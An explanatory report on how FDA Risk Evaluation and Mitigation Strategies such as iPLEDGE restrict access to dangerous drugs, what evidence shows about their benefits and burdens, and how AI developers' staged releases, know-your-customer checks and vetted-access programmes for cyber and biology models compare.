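# FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies as a Model for Restricted AI Deployment

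## What is a REMS, and how does it control who gets a drug?

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety programme for a particular drug. Under a 2007 statute, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the drug's manufacturer to run one. The mildest kind involves only a leaflet for patients or a letter to doctors. The strictest kind limits who may prescribe the drug, which pharmacies may stock it and which patients may take it, and a pharmacist must check that those limits are met before dispensing it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have started to restrict some capabilities to vetted users in a similar way.

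Ordinary drug regulation in the United States requires premarket approval, which means a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed its tests and agreed. The FDA can approve the drug with a label that warns of its risks, or refuse it. Neither option works well for isotretinoin, which treats severe nodular acne that has resisted other treatment, including antibiotics. The drug also causes life-threatening birth defects, and iPLEDGE REMS's *Pharmacist Guide* (2023), a manual for the drug's safety programme, warns of an extremely high risk at any dose, "even for short periods of time". These defects are avoidable if nobody takes the drug while pregnant. A warning label relies on each doctor and patient to prevent that, while a ban would take the drug from everyone with severe acne, including all those who cannot become pregnant.

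The FDA considers a product safe if its risks are acceptable given how much good it should do for the people meant to take it and what other treatments they have, according to *The Limits of Risk and the Concept of the REMS*, a chapter in a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. A drug can therefore be too dangerous to sell freely but still safe enough to sell under conditions. The handbook, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development, Second Edition*, adds that a REMS is practical because the FDA can adjust a REMS more easily than pull a product from the market.

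### From thalidomide to the 2007 Act

The pattern goes back to thalidomide. Companies in many countries sold it in the late 1950s and early 1960s as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb malformations in thousands of children. The FDA had kept it off the US market. In 1998 the agency approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but only with a programme in which the manufacturer registered every prescriber, pharmacy and patient.

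Isotretinoin took longer to reach the same point. The FDA approved it in 1982 with warnings about pregnancy. Its maker added a voluntary education programme in 1988, and from 2002 doctors put a sticker on each prescription to attest that the patient had met the conditions, including a negative pregnancy test. Pregnancies continued, and the iPLEDGE programme began in 2005. FDA slides describe it as the first "access system" for the drug. Only registered and qualified patients receive isotretinoin, and a single plan covers the original brand and its generic copies.

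At that stage iPLEDGE was a risk minimization action plan, which companies agreed with the FDA while the agency had no specific statutory power to impose one. Congress gave the FDA that power in the FDA Amendments Act of September 2007, which also required the stricter existing plans to become REMS. iPLEDGE became one in October 2010. The conversion changed the programme's legal basis but, according to FDA's page of programme updates, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, it changed nothing substantive for patients, prescribers or pharmacies.

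### What the statute allows

The power sits in section 505-1 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (title 21, section 355-1). The FDA may require a REMS if it finds one necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. When it makes that finding for a new drug it has to weigh six factors:

- how many people are likely to use the drug;
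- how serious the disease is;
- how much benefit the drug should bring;
- how long treatment lasts;
- how serious the known or potential harms are, and how often they occur anyway among the likely users;
- whether the drug is a new molecular entity, meaning an active ingredient new to the market.

The agency can also impose a REMS on a drug already on sale, but only when it learns of new safety information. The company then normally has 120 days to propose a programme.

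The only part required in every REMS that a brand manufacturer submits is a timetable for assessing whether the programme works. The FDA can add a Medication Guide (a leaflet that the patient gets with the drug), a plan for informing doctors and, if abuse or overdose is a concern, special packaging or a means of disposal. The strictest part of a REMS is the elements to assure safe use (ETASU). Congress lets the FDA require them only if the drug is effective but so dangerous that the agency would refuse or withdraw approval without them. If the drug first came to market without ETASU, the agency must also find that the milder measures are not enough. ETASU therefore give patients access to drugs "that would otherwise be unavailable", in the words of the statute's heading.

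There are six kinds, and one REMS may combine several.

1. **Prescribers need training, experience or certification.** An older FDA document gives the steps for Juxtapid, a cholesterol drug: the doctor reads the prescribing information, completes a training module and sends in a signed enrolment form.
2. **Pharmacies and other dispensers need certification.** A pharmacy that wants to sell isotretinoin enrols in iPLEDGE, puts one person in charge of compliance and trains its staff.
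3. **Only certain settings may dispense the drug.** When the FDA approved Spravato, a nasal spray for depression that can cause heavy sedation, in 2019, it required patients to take the spray inside a certified clinic. They could not carry it home.
4. **The patient needs documented evidence of safe conditions.** For isotretinoin this means a negative pregnancy test.
5. **Someone must monitor the patient.** Staff at a Spravato clinic had to watch each patient for at least two hours after a dose.
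6. **Every patient goes into a registry,** a record through which the manufacturer can follow use and outcomes. Spravato's programme enrolled all outpatients in one.

Congress also limited what the FDA may require. The elements must be in proportion to a specific serious risk listed on the drug's label. They may not be "unduly burdensome" on patients' access, especially for people with life-threatening illness and people in rural or medically underserved areas. As far as practicable, they must fit the systems that pharmacies and wholesalers already use. The law also bars manufacturers from using ETASU to block or delay a generic competitor. A restricted supply chain makes this abuse tempting because the competitor needs samples of the original drug for its tests.

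RAPS's *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (2024) reported that only 67 of 312 REMS programmes were still active. Many of those that had ended had required little beyond a patient leaflet. In late 2014, 39 of about 75 programmes (52%) included elements to assure safe use (ETASU), according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an FDA article for family doctors. The rest only supplied information. The FDA publishes running totals of active programmes and of those with ETASU on its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard*.

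### Who runs the programme and who polices it

The FDA decides whether a drug needs a REMS and approves its terms. Manufacturers must "develop, implement, and assess" the programme, according to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about REMS*. They also pay for it, though doctors and pharmacies pay for their own staff time. The makers of isotretinoin act jointly through the Isotretinoin Products Manufacturers Group (IPMG), which uses an outside administrator for the database.

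This arrangement puts private managers between the regulator and the patient. Its weakness showed in December 2021, when iPLEDGE moved to a new platform and many users could not log in. The FDA proposed two temporary fixes, but the manufacturers said they could not implement either quickly and built a different tool. A month after the new platform launched, the FDA said significant work remained.

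Enforcement has the same two layers. Manufacturers, or auditors acting for them, inspect pharmacies, and iPLEDGE has a written policy on non-compliance. A pharmacy that dispenses isotretinoin without authorisation is deactivated for 90 days, according to the iPLEDGE REMS guide, and must return its unused stock. Pharmacies may buy only from registered wholesalers and may not lend or sell the drug to each other, so deactivation cuts off a pharmacy's supply as well as its permission to dispense. Under the statute, the manufacturer need only take "reasonable steps" to monitor doctors and pharmacists.

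The FDA's own penalties fall on the manufacturer. The same Act sets civil fines of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. If a violation continues after written notice, the fine doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million for any 30-day period and $10 million in total. A drug whose maker breaks its REMS also counts as misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship. For a successful product, the shipping ban probably matters more than the fines.

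The manufacturer must submit an assessment of the REMS to the FDA within 18 months of approval, another by three years and a third in the seventh year. Each assessment must report how far the programme is meeting each of its goals. The FDA can order an extra assessment at any time. After the third year, it can drop the remaining ones if it judges that the company has identified the drug's serious risks and is managing them adequately.

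The manufacturer may propose adding, changing or removing any element of a REMS, with reasons. The FDA may also demand a proposal from the manufacturer, normally within 120 days, and then has 180 days to act on it (60 for minor changes). If the FDA misses its deadline, the existing programme stays in force. A company that disagrees about particular elements after approval can take the dispute to the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of federal scientists and clinicians, but it cannot ask the board to overturn the decision to require a REMS.

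The FDA often modifies REMS, but changes can be slow. When it launched its dashboard in 2023, it had approved more than 700 modifications since 2008, across nearly 300 programmes. On 30 November 2023, the agency told isotretinoin makers to relax several iPLEDGE rules. FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* allowed six months for their proposal and six for the agency's review, which pointed to approval by late 2024. The FDA did not approve the changes until 9 February 2026. The new rules were due to start on 8 August, but FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026) allowed more time for software testing by moving the date to 15 November, almost three years after the original instruction. In the meantime, the FDA used enforcement discretion, announcing that it would not object if prescribers departed from certain testing rules that were still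 in force.

The FDA can remove controls altogether, and it can also bring them back. PharmaNow's *FDA Removes ERA Embryofetal Toxicity REMS Requirements* (2026) reported in May that the agency now considers labelling alone adequate to convey the risk of birth defects from endothelin receptor antagonists, a class used mainly for high blood pressure in the lungs. Two drugs in the class, bosentan and sparsentan, kept their separate controls against liver damage. Halpern (2026), in *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner as Diamantas Exits*, reported that a safety review due by March could bring back restrictions on how pharmacies dispense mifepristone, which ends early pregnancies.

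### One patient's path through iPLEDGE

Suppose a patient who can become pregnant sees a dermatologist for isotretinoin under the rules the FDA approved in February 2026. The dermatologist must already be certified in iPLEDGE, the drug's REMS. Otherwise, no pharmacy can get permission to fill the prescription.

At the first visit, the dermatologist classifies the patient as able or unable to get pregnant and explains the risk to a fetus. The patient signs a consent form, takes a first pregnancy test and joins the programme's database. The patient also commits to using a primary form of contraception, such as an implant or the pill, and a secondary one, such as condoms. iPLEDGE REMS's *Guide for Patients Who Can Get Pregnant* (2021) requires the patient to use both for 30 days before starting treatment.

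Kaiser Permanente's *Timeline for initial prescription via iPledge if you can get pregnant* puts the second test about 30 days after the first, which here is 1 February. Both tests before treatment must take place in a medical setting, such as a doctor's office or a laboratory. A positive result ends the process. After a negative result, the dermatologist enters it and the two contraceptive methods in the database, confirms that the counselling took place, and writes a prescription for at most 30 days.

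The patient must also use a personal account to answer questions about preventing pregnancy and separately enter the same two methods of contraception. The iPLEDGE REMS guide requires the primary method to match in both entries. If the patient answers incorrectly or the primary methods don't match, the record stays incomplete, and the patient may not find out until they get to the pharmacy.

All of these conditions take effect at the pharmacy. The pharmacist requests a risk management authorisation from the system online or by telephone, which IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023) describes as the last contact with the system before the patient gets the drug. If the record is complete, the system issues an authorisation number and a date after which the pharmacist may not dispense the capsules. If anything is missing (the test result, the counselling, the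 patient's answers), it issues no number, and the pharmacist must not dispense the drug, even with the dermatologist's signature.

The authorisation also expires after seven days, counting the day of the test, so a patient tested on 1 February has until 7 February to collect the drug. After that the pharmacy has to reverse the authorisation and put the capsules back in stock. Under the old rules, a patient who missed this first window had to wait 19 days before trying again. The new rules allow a repeat test at once, but a patient who has not yet had a first dose must take that test in a medical setting.

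In March the patient repeats the process without the 30-day wait. In *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026), the National Community Pharmacists Association reminds its members that isotretinoin has no refills, so each month's supply needs a new prescription and a new authorisation. The patient needs another negative pregnancy test, the doctor and patient must make their entries again, and a new seven-day window applies. The patient may now take the monthly test at home if the dermatologist permits. Tests are also required at the end of treatment and a month later, according to iPLEDGE REMS's *Patient Informed Consent About Birth Defects*. A patient who becomes pregnant during this time must stop the drug immediately, and the prescriber reports the pregnancy to the programme.

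Patients who cannot become pregnant face fewer requirements. The doctor counsels them at enrolment and no longer has to document counselling every month, and they have no pregnancy tests or deadline for collecting the drug. The pharmacist still needs an authorisation for every fill.

The system relies on what people enter into its database. It can confirm that a doctor recorded a negative pregnancy test, but not whose urine was tested or whether anyone used the contraception they listed. The FDA acknowledges this in its terms for home testing, which require prescribers to set up procedures against misread and falsified results. The software does ensure that, every month and for every patient, someone who could lose their certification has vouched that the conditions were met.

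### The terms for AI access

An AI model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can decide, account by account, who may use the model and for what. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking, the provider verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they want the service for, before serving them. Under gated access, which companies also call "trusted access" or "managed access", the developer offers a model or a capability only to users it has vetted. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, to more users or with more functions, as evidence about its risks comes in. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can then no longer refuse them access.

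## Have REMS programmes prevented harm, and at what cost?

Nobody knows how much harm most REMS programmes have prevented. Manufacturers' assessments are meant to show this, but they are often incomplete. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety*, a 2013 report by the inspector general of the US health department, covered 49 programmes. Nearly half of the assessments lacked information that the FDA had asked for, and the FDA had found that only seven of the programmes were meeting all their goals. The agency also had no reliable method for measuring whether a REMS worked. In 2020 the inspector general's office also called the effectiveness of the opioid programmes uncertain.

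A REMS is hard to evaluate because it usually starts nationwide all at once and covers every patient, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. They have to compare different periods or countries instead. iPLEDGE is the most studied programme and the largest, with more than 20,000 prescribers, 50,000 pharmacies and 300,000 new patients a year.

### Isotretinoin: fewer pregnancies, uncertain cause

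*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (2011), by Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, is the most careful comparison of iPLEDGE with the older sticker scheme. It used the California records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care system, to follow 8,344 women who could become pregnant and filled a prescription for isotretinoin between March 2004 and February 2008. iPLEDGE replaced the sticker scheme halfway through that period. The researchers confirmed each pregnancy from medical charts, so their count did not depend on reports to the programme. They found 29 exposed pregnancies in 9,912 courses of treatment, with rates of 3.11 per 1,000 courses under the sticker scheme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE.

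A difference that small could easily be chance (P = 0.69). The hazard ratio, which compares the risk under the two programmes, was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.61), so the data are consistent with anything from a cut in risk of almost two-thirds to an increase of about 60%. With only 29 pregnancies, the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. It also compared iPLEDGE with a scheme that already called for pregnancy tests, so it cannot show how iPLEDGE compares with no programme.

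Tkachenko and colleagues (2019), in *JAMA Dermatology*, counted 6,740 pregnancies on isotretinoin reported nationwide to the FDA's adverse event database between 1997 and 2017. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006 and fell to between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 onwards.

This fall may not show that iPLEDGE worked, because the peak came in the year the programme took full effect. iPLEDGE registered every patient and asked doctors to report every pregnancy, so some of the peak may be better detection. According to MDedge's *iPledge*, the dermatologist Arielle Nagler gave other reasons for the later fall in an editorial on the study: more use of long-acting contraceptives, better education about contraception, and doctors tiring of filing reports. HCPLive reports that Nagler also warned that pregnancies might have dropped because people who can become pregnant were struggling to get the drug.

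For recent years, prescription figures in FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing for its outside advisers, count against that last explanation. Pharmacies filled about 504,000 isotretinoin prescriptions for female patients in 2013 and just over a million in 2022. Reports of pregnancy stayed roughly level over that period, so either the risk per prescription fell or a smaller share of pregnancies reached the database. The figures start too late to help explain the steep drop after 2006.

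The FDA concluded that iPLEDGE met its goal of preventing fetal exposure in all five reporting periods from March 2017 to December 2021. In each period the programme received reports of 182 to 189 pregnancies, at least 93% of which involved exposure to the drug. That is 0.6 to 0.9 per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant and had received authorisation for at least one prescription. The steady rate suggests that the programme was not getting worse, but it is weak evidence of how many pregnancies there would have been without it. Better evidence of the programme's effect is that the second pregnancy test detected between 20 and 48 pregnancies in each period before the first dose, all in patients who had tested negative about a month earlier.

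Canada offers a rough comparison because its programme is voluntary. It calls for written consent, two negative tests before treatment and two forms of contraception, but no pharmacy system enforces these steps. Canadian researchers studied 59,271 female patients in four provinces and found 186 to 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on the definition, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, a study of press coverage of their work. That is 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 users, several times the rate in iPLEDGE's registry, but the Canadian researchers searched health records, whereas the registry depends on reports. The Canadian rate is 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses of treatment (102,308 in total), and Kaiser's rate of 2.67 under iPLEDGE falls in the middle of that range. The populations and methods differ too much to call the two programmes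 equal, but it is hard to find a large advantage for the compulsory one.

The FDA's advisers reviewed iPLEDGE in 2011 and thought it assured safe use, though they were still worried about pregnancies. Their chair said the programme might have "maximized our ability to control people" and that some failures were inevitable unless the FDA banned the drug.

### Fentanyl: the condition nobody checked

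Rapid-acting fentanyl products, such as lozenges and sprays, treat sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have built up a tolerance to them. The same dose can stop breathing in someone without that tolerance. From 2012 a shared REMS required doctors, pharmacies and outpatients to enrol, and doctors had to acknowledge in writing that only opioid-tolerant patients should receive these products. The pharmacy software verified the enrolments but not whether the patient had been taking opioids.

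Rollman and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2019) obtained the manufacturers' assessments and the FDA's reviews through a freedom of information request. Analyses of insurance claims in the assessments estimated that between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients were not opioid-tolerant. The true share may be lower because claims miss drugs that patients pay for in cash, but the programme could be considered effective only if this error were very large.

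Until the FDA's advisers reviewed the programme in 2018, it had some standing as a model for others, and Pink Sheet's *Asleep At The Switch?* suggested that the review might affect the REMS model as a whole. In December 2020 the FDA began to require doctors to document opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and it added a patient registry. For the previous eight years, the programme had controlled who was enrolled but not whether patients were opioid-tolerant, which determined whether the drug was safe or deadly for them.

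### Clozapine: a useful test and a costly gate

Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. In a small share of patients it depletes neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and an ordinary infection can then be fatal. When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required pharmacists to have an acceptable blood count before dispensing more, a rule doctors summed up as "no blood, no drug". Each manufacturer kept its own registry until 2015, when the FDA merged them into a single REMS. Patients had a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and then every month for as long as they took the drug.

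The evidence for the blood tests is good by the standards of this field. In the first five years of the original manufacturer's registry, Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) found 382 cases of agranulocytosis, the most severe loss of neutrophils, and 12 deaths among 99,502 patients. They would have expected 995 cases and 149 deaths from the rates seen before approval. A projection is weaker evidence than a control group, and treatment of agranulocytosis may have improved in the meantime. But the gap in deaths is large, and there is an obvious mechanism. A blood test can show the neutrophil count falling before an infection takes hold, and the doctor can then stop the drug.

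The reporting rule is harder to defend. Few patients who might benefit from clozapine receive it. Stroup and colleagues (2014) studied people on Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, and found that clozapine made up only 5.5% of new antipsychotic treatments among patients whose records suggested that other drugs had failed. Frequent blood tests, serious side effects and doctors' unfamiliarity with the drug all contribute to its low use, and nobody has separated the registry's effect from theirs.

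The programme could also interrupt successful treatment, which is dangerous because psychosis can return quickly when a patient suddenly stops clozapine. When the REMS moved to a new platform in November 2021, so many doctors and pharmacists had trouble with it that within days the FDA told pharmacists they could dispense clozapine without an authorisation.

Three years later, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the REMS was not necessary for safe use. In February 2025 the agency said it no longer expected anyone to report blood counts before dispensing, and in June it removed the programme. It said that the risk remained but that the REMS was no longer needed for the benefits to outweigh it, and that ending the programme should reduce the burden on clinics and improve access. The label still tells doctors to test on a schedule, but the FDA is now relying on them to do so without pharmacists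 withholding the drug if they don't.

### Delays, paperwork and blocked competitors

The FDA defines the burden of a REMS as the effort it requires beyond good clinical care. For isotretinoin, the FDA had one rough measure of this, the number of times the system refused to authorise a prescription. In each of the five reporting periods, the system refused between 970,000 and 2.3 million requests for women who could become pregnant and between 331,000 and 907,000 for men. One prescription can be refused several times and still go through once somebody fills in the missing entry, so these figures don't show how many patients were turned away. The manufacturers' assessments had little on how long patients waited, so the programme's burden is about as poorly measured as its benefits.

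System changes caused the worst disruptions. When iPLEDGE began in 2005 and 2006, callers overwhelmed its call centre, and any patient who missed the seven-day window for collecting the drug had to wait another 23 days. This rule applied to men too until October 2006, when the FDA had the manufacturers exempt them. iPLEDGE's failure in December 2021 began when the contractor that ran the database and call centre decided to quit. The user records did not merge properly into its successor's system, and the resulting login failures disrupted patients' treatment. Clozapine's new REMS platform had failed a month earlier.

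Routine paperwork matters more in long-term treatment. Thalidomide and its relatives lenalidomide and pomalidomide treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and patients may take them for years. Prescribers must complete a survey every month to get an authorisation number, according to NCODA (2026), an organisation for cancer pharmacy. Pharmacies may dispense at most 28 days' supply, without refills, and only when the patient has no more than seven days' supply left. The manufacturer, Bristol Myers Squibb, decides which specialty pharmacies may dispense the drugs.

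Manufacturers can use this control over supply against competitors. If only approved pharmacies can buy a drug, its manufacturer can cite safety and refuse to sell samples to a generic competitor. The 2007 Act banned this practice but gave generic companies no practical way to enforce the ban. Mylan, a generic manufacturer, sued Celgene in 2014 for withholding samples of thalidomide and lenalidomide, and Celgene settled in 2019.

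Since December 2019, the CREATES Act has allowed a generic developer to sue a brand manufacturer that will not sell it enough samples on commercially reasonable terms. If the drug has a REMS with ETASU, the FDA must first confirm that the developer will handle the drug safely. A court can order the sale and award legal costs, plus a penalty of up to the revenue the brand manufacturer earned from the drug during the delay. The Act also made it easier for a generic manufacturer to run a separate, comparable REMS. Previously, the two manufacturers usually had to agree on a shared REMS, and the brand manufacturer could delay its competitor by prolonging the negotiations.

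### How the FDA loosens a programme

On 23 November 2026 the FDA told the manufacturers of thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide to lighten their REMS programmes. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that patients will no longer complete a survey before starting treatment, and female patients who cannot become pregnant will no longer repeat one every six months. Doctors will be able to let patients take pregnancy tests at home in some situations. The number of tests will stay the same, and pharmacies will still need a confirmed negative result before dispensing. The FDA had accepted these terms in August for iberdomide, a new drug of the same class, and it now says the older programmes "can be less burdensome than historically required". The FDA set no deadline for the changes, and the old rules apply until it approves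 them.

The FDA has therefore kept the test and relaxed the conditions around it, as it did for isotretinoin in February. The agency had little data on whether home tests are as safe. iPLEDGE allowed them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and reported pregnancies held steady, but the system did not record where each test took place. In the last reporting period, 66 of the 184 patients with a reported pregnancy said they had used a home test. Nobody can tell whether that share is high without knowing how many other patients used one. FDA staff recommended against home testing in 2023, partly because some patients had falsified results, but the agency later allowed it.

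The FDA sometimes ends a REMS when it decides that ordinary medical practice can manage the risks without it. In June 2025 it ended the REMS for CAR T-cell therapies, which treat blood cancers with the patient's own modified immune cells and can cause dangerous inflammation and nerve damage. AABB's *FDA Eliminates REMS for Approved CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2025) reports that the agency's main reason was that specialists now had experience and guidelines for managing both problems. The FDA also wanted to reduce the burden on hospitals and improve access.

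Manufacturers also have to say whether a programme should change, and why. In a 2026 letter about lenalidomide, the FDA asks the company to explain how any modification it proposes would affect the serious risk, patients' access or the burden on health care. If the company proposes none, it must explain why the programme should stay as it is.

### Which controls have evidence behind them

The best-supported control is an objective test whose result must be on record before the pharmacist can dispense. The FDA has figures for three versions of this rule for isotretinoin. Under the voluntary programme that began in 1988, 36% of women had no pregnancy test before treatment. Under the sticker scheme, well over 90% of prescriptions carried the sticker meant to confirm a test, but about 9% of women who received a stickered prescription said they had not been tested. Under iPLEDGE, pharmacies dispensed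 the drug without authorisation 0.6 to 2 times for every 10,000 authorised prescriptions.

These measures differ, and an authorisation proves only that someone entered a result. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (2016), a review of patient charts, found so much discordant data that it questioned the system's efficacy. But iPLEDGE did detect pregnancies before treatment, and clozapine's blood counts also suggest that required testing can catch real risks.

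Promises about behaviour have a much poorer record. Prescribers most often attributed pregnancies among isotretinoin patients to the patient not using the two required methods of contraception (23% to 36%), followed by contraceptive failure (8% to 28%). The fentanyl programme similarly relied on doctors' written assurances.

Some evidence supports limiting patients to a 30-day supply of isotretinoin. Between one and eight pregnancies in each reporting period involved leftover capsules, so these do cause harm, but no study has measured how much the limit reduces it.

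The 19-day wait after a missed first collection, which the FDA has now abolished, prevented some exposures but delayed treatment for many more patients. Between 15% and 20% of patients who could become pregnant had to wait, which would be more than 20,000 of those newly registered in the last, nine-month reporting period. Since 2017, the wait has led to the discovery of 12 pregnancies.

The rule that doctors log monthly counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant has even less support. It caused 72% to 78% of refused authorisations in that group in the year to February 2023, and these patients were never at risk of the injury iPLEDGE exists to prevent.

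Signing the patient agreement required for mifepristone did not improve patients' knowledge in a 2026 randomised trial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, according to RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*. Patients must read and sign the form, which covers the drug's use, its risks and when to seek help, before taking the drug. The registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), lists 637 participants at five clinics. All of them first had standard counselling and the drug's Medication Guide. One group then answered 12 questions before seeing the form, and the other answered them after signing it. The trial therefore tested only what the form adds to counselling. It measured knowledge on the day of the visit and did not measure complications.

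Better knowledge may not be enough to prevent harm. In surveys, at least 97% of isotretinoin prescribers understood the risk of birth defects, and more than 85% of patients who could become pregnant passed the monthly quiz on the first attempt. The programme still received more than 180 reports of pregnancy in each period.

The pregnancy registry could help explain those failures, but taking part is voluntary and the interviews are long. For 95 of the 184 pregnancies in the last period, the manufacturers had no data on the cause. At least a third of pregnancies are lost to follow-up. By 2023, FDA staff doubted whether pregnancy outcomes were worth recording, since doctors already know what isotretinoin does to a fetus, but the staff wanted to keep asking how each exposure had happened.

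## How do access controls for dangerous AI capabilities compare with a REMS?

AI developers mostly verify a customer's identity once, before giving access. iPLEDGE, the REMS for isotretinoin, also certifies people at the start, but a patient who can become pregnant must then answer questions about the risk and have a new negative pregnancy test before every month's supply. The AI programmes resemble a REMS more closely in how they sort users into tiers, limit where people may use a model and monitor what they do with it. But the companies write their own terms, while the FDA has to approve the terms of a REMS.

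### Staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI controlled when people got the model but not who got it, and it could not withdraw a version once people had downloaded it.

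Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a class of models that are very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to a few users at a time. In April 2026 it gave a preview to nearly 50 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It then invited another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including utilities and health care providers. Anthropic wanted defenders to have time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers got access to similar models.

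Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology and passes the user to a less capable model. Vetted partners kept the version without those blocks. Anthropic made the same split with its next models in September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes, and again in November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and perform differently only where Fable's safeguards intervene.

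OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own condition for the next stage. OpenAI waited to see whether people misused GPT-2, and Anthropic waited for its own safeguards.

### Know-your-customer checks

Some KYC proposals for AI concern the people who train models, and others concern the people who use them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) deals with training. The most capable models need so much computation that most developers rent it from cloud companies. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make those companies verify any customer whose computing use passes a threshold, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile. The government could also order a company to refuse a customer. Cloud companies already track chip-hours for billing, so they would not have to collect new usage data. They can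 also shut off an account at any time, whereas a government can't get back chips it has let leave the country.

With these checks, the government would know who is training powerful models, but not what people later do with them, which Egan and Heim left outside the scope of their paper. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a developer can control later use by limiting a model's dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses.

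In banking, know-your-customer (KYC) checks continue after a customer opens an account. Banks learn each customer's normal activity so they can spot anything unusual, and they examine high-risk customers more closely. In a practitioner's blog post, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton finds both practices in Anthropic's vetting programme for security work, which rejects commands that look malicious and requires an extra review for offensive security work.

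### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company later added tiers for users willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks, such as breaking into a client's network to test it.

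Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and how they plan to use the models. Red is for approved businesses and requires stronger verification. OpenAI lists no test of what applicants know about safe use. Completing an identity check or making a purchase does not guarantee approval.

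In return, the models refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several vulnerabilities into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95.0% of them. The general model it was built on completed 2.0% for Blue users and 1.5% with standard safeguards. Blue access therefore barely increases how many of the most dangerous requests the model completes, so OpenAI's weaker checks on individuals create less risk than they might seem to. A newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval even within Red.

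After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and with the newer models the user also has to turn it on for each request. This last step is a little like iPLEDGE's authorisation for each prescription, except that the user does not have to supply new evidence.

OpenAI monitors use and forbids customers to resell access or to test systems without permission. The programme's terms require customers to vouch for the information in their applications, report any material change, and tell OpenAI at once if they suspect that someone has misused their credentials. OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. iPLEDGE also cuts off pharmacies that break its rules, but under a written policy. *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

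### GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research, could also help someone make a biological weapon. In April, OpenAI limited access to business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and in an update on 11 September it extended access to eligible organisations worldwide. These organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

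The institution carries much of the responsibility. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that someone authorised to represent the organisation applies, verifies the organisation and describes the research. Labs at US universities can apply through their lead researcher. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator must separately accept the terms before the organisation gives individual researchers access. iPLEDGE similarly requires each pharmacy to put one person in charge of compliance.

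GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research offers a stronger model for frontier biology. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, who have passed a further review. Organisations that need only OpenAI's general models for biology apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, where they describe themselves and their proposed uses.

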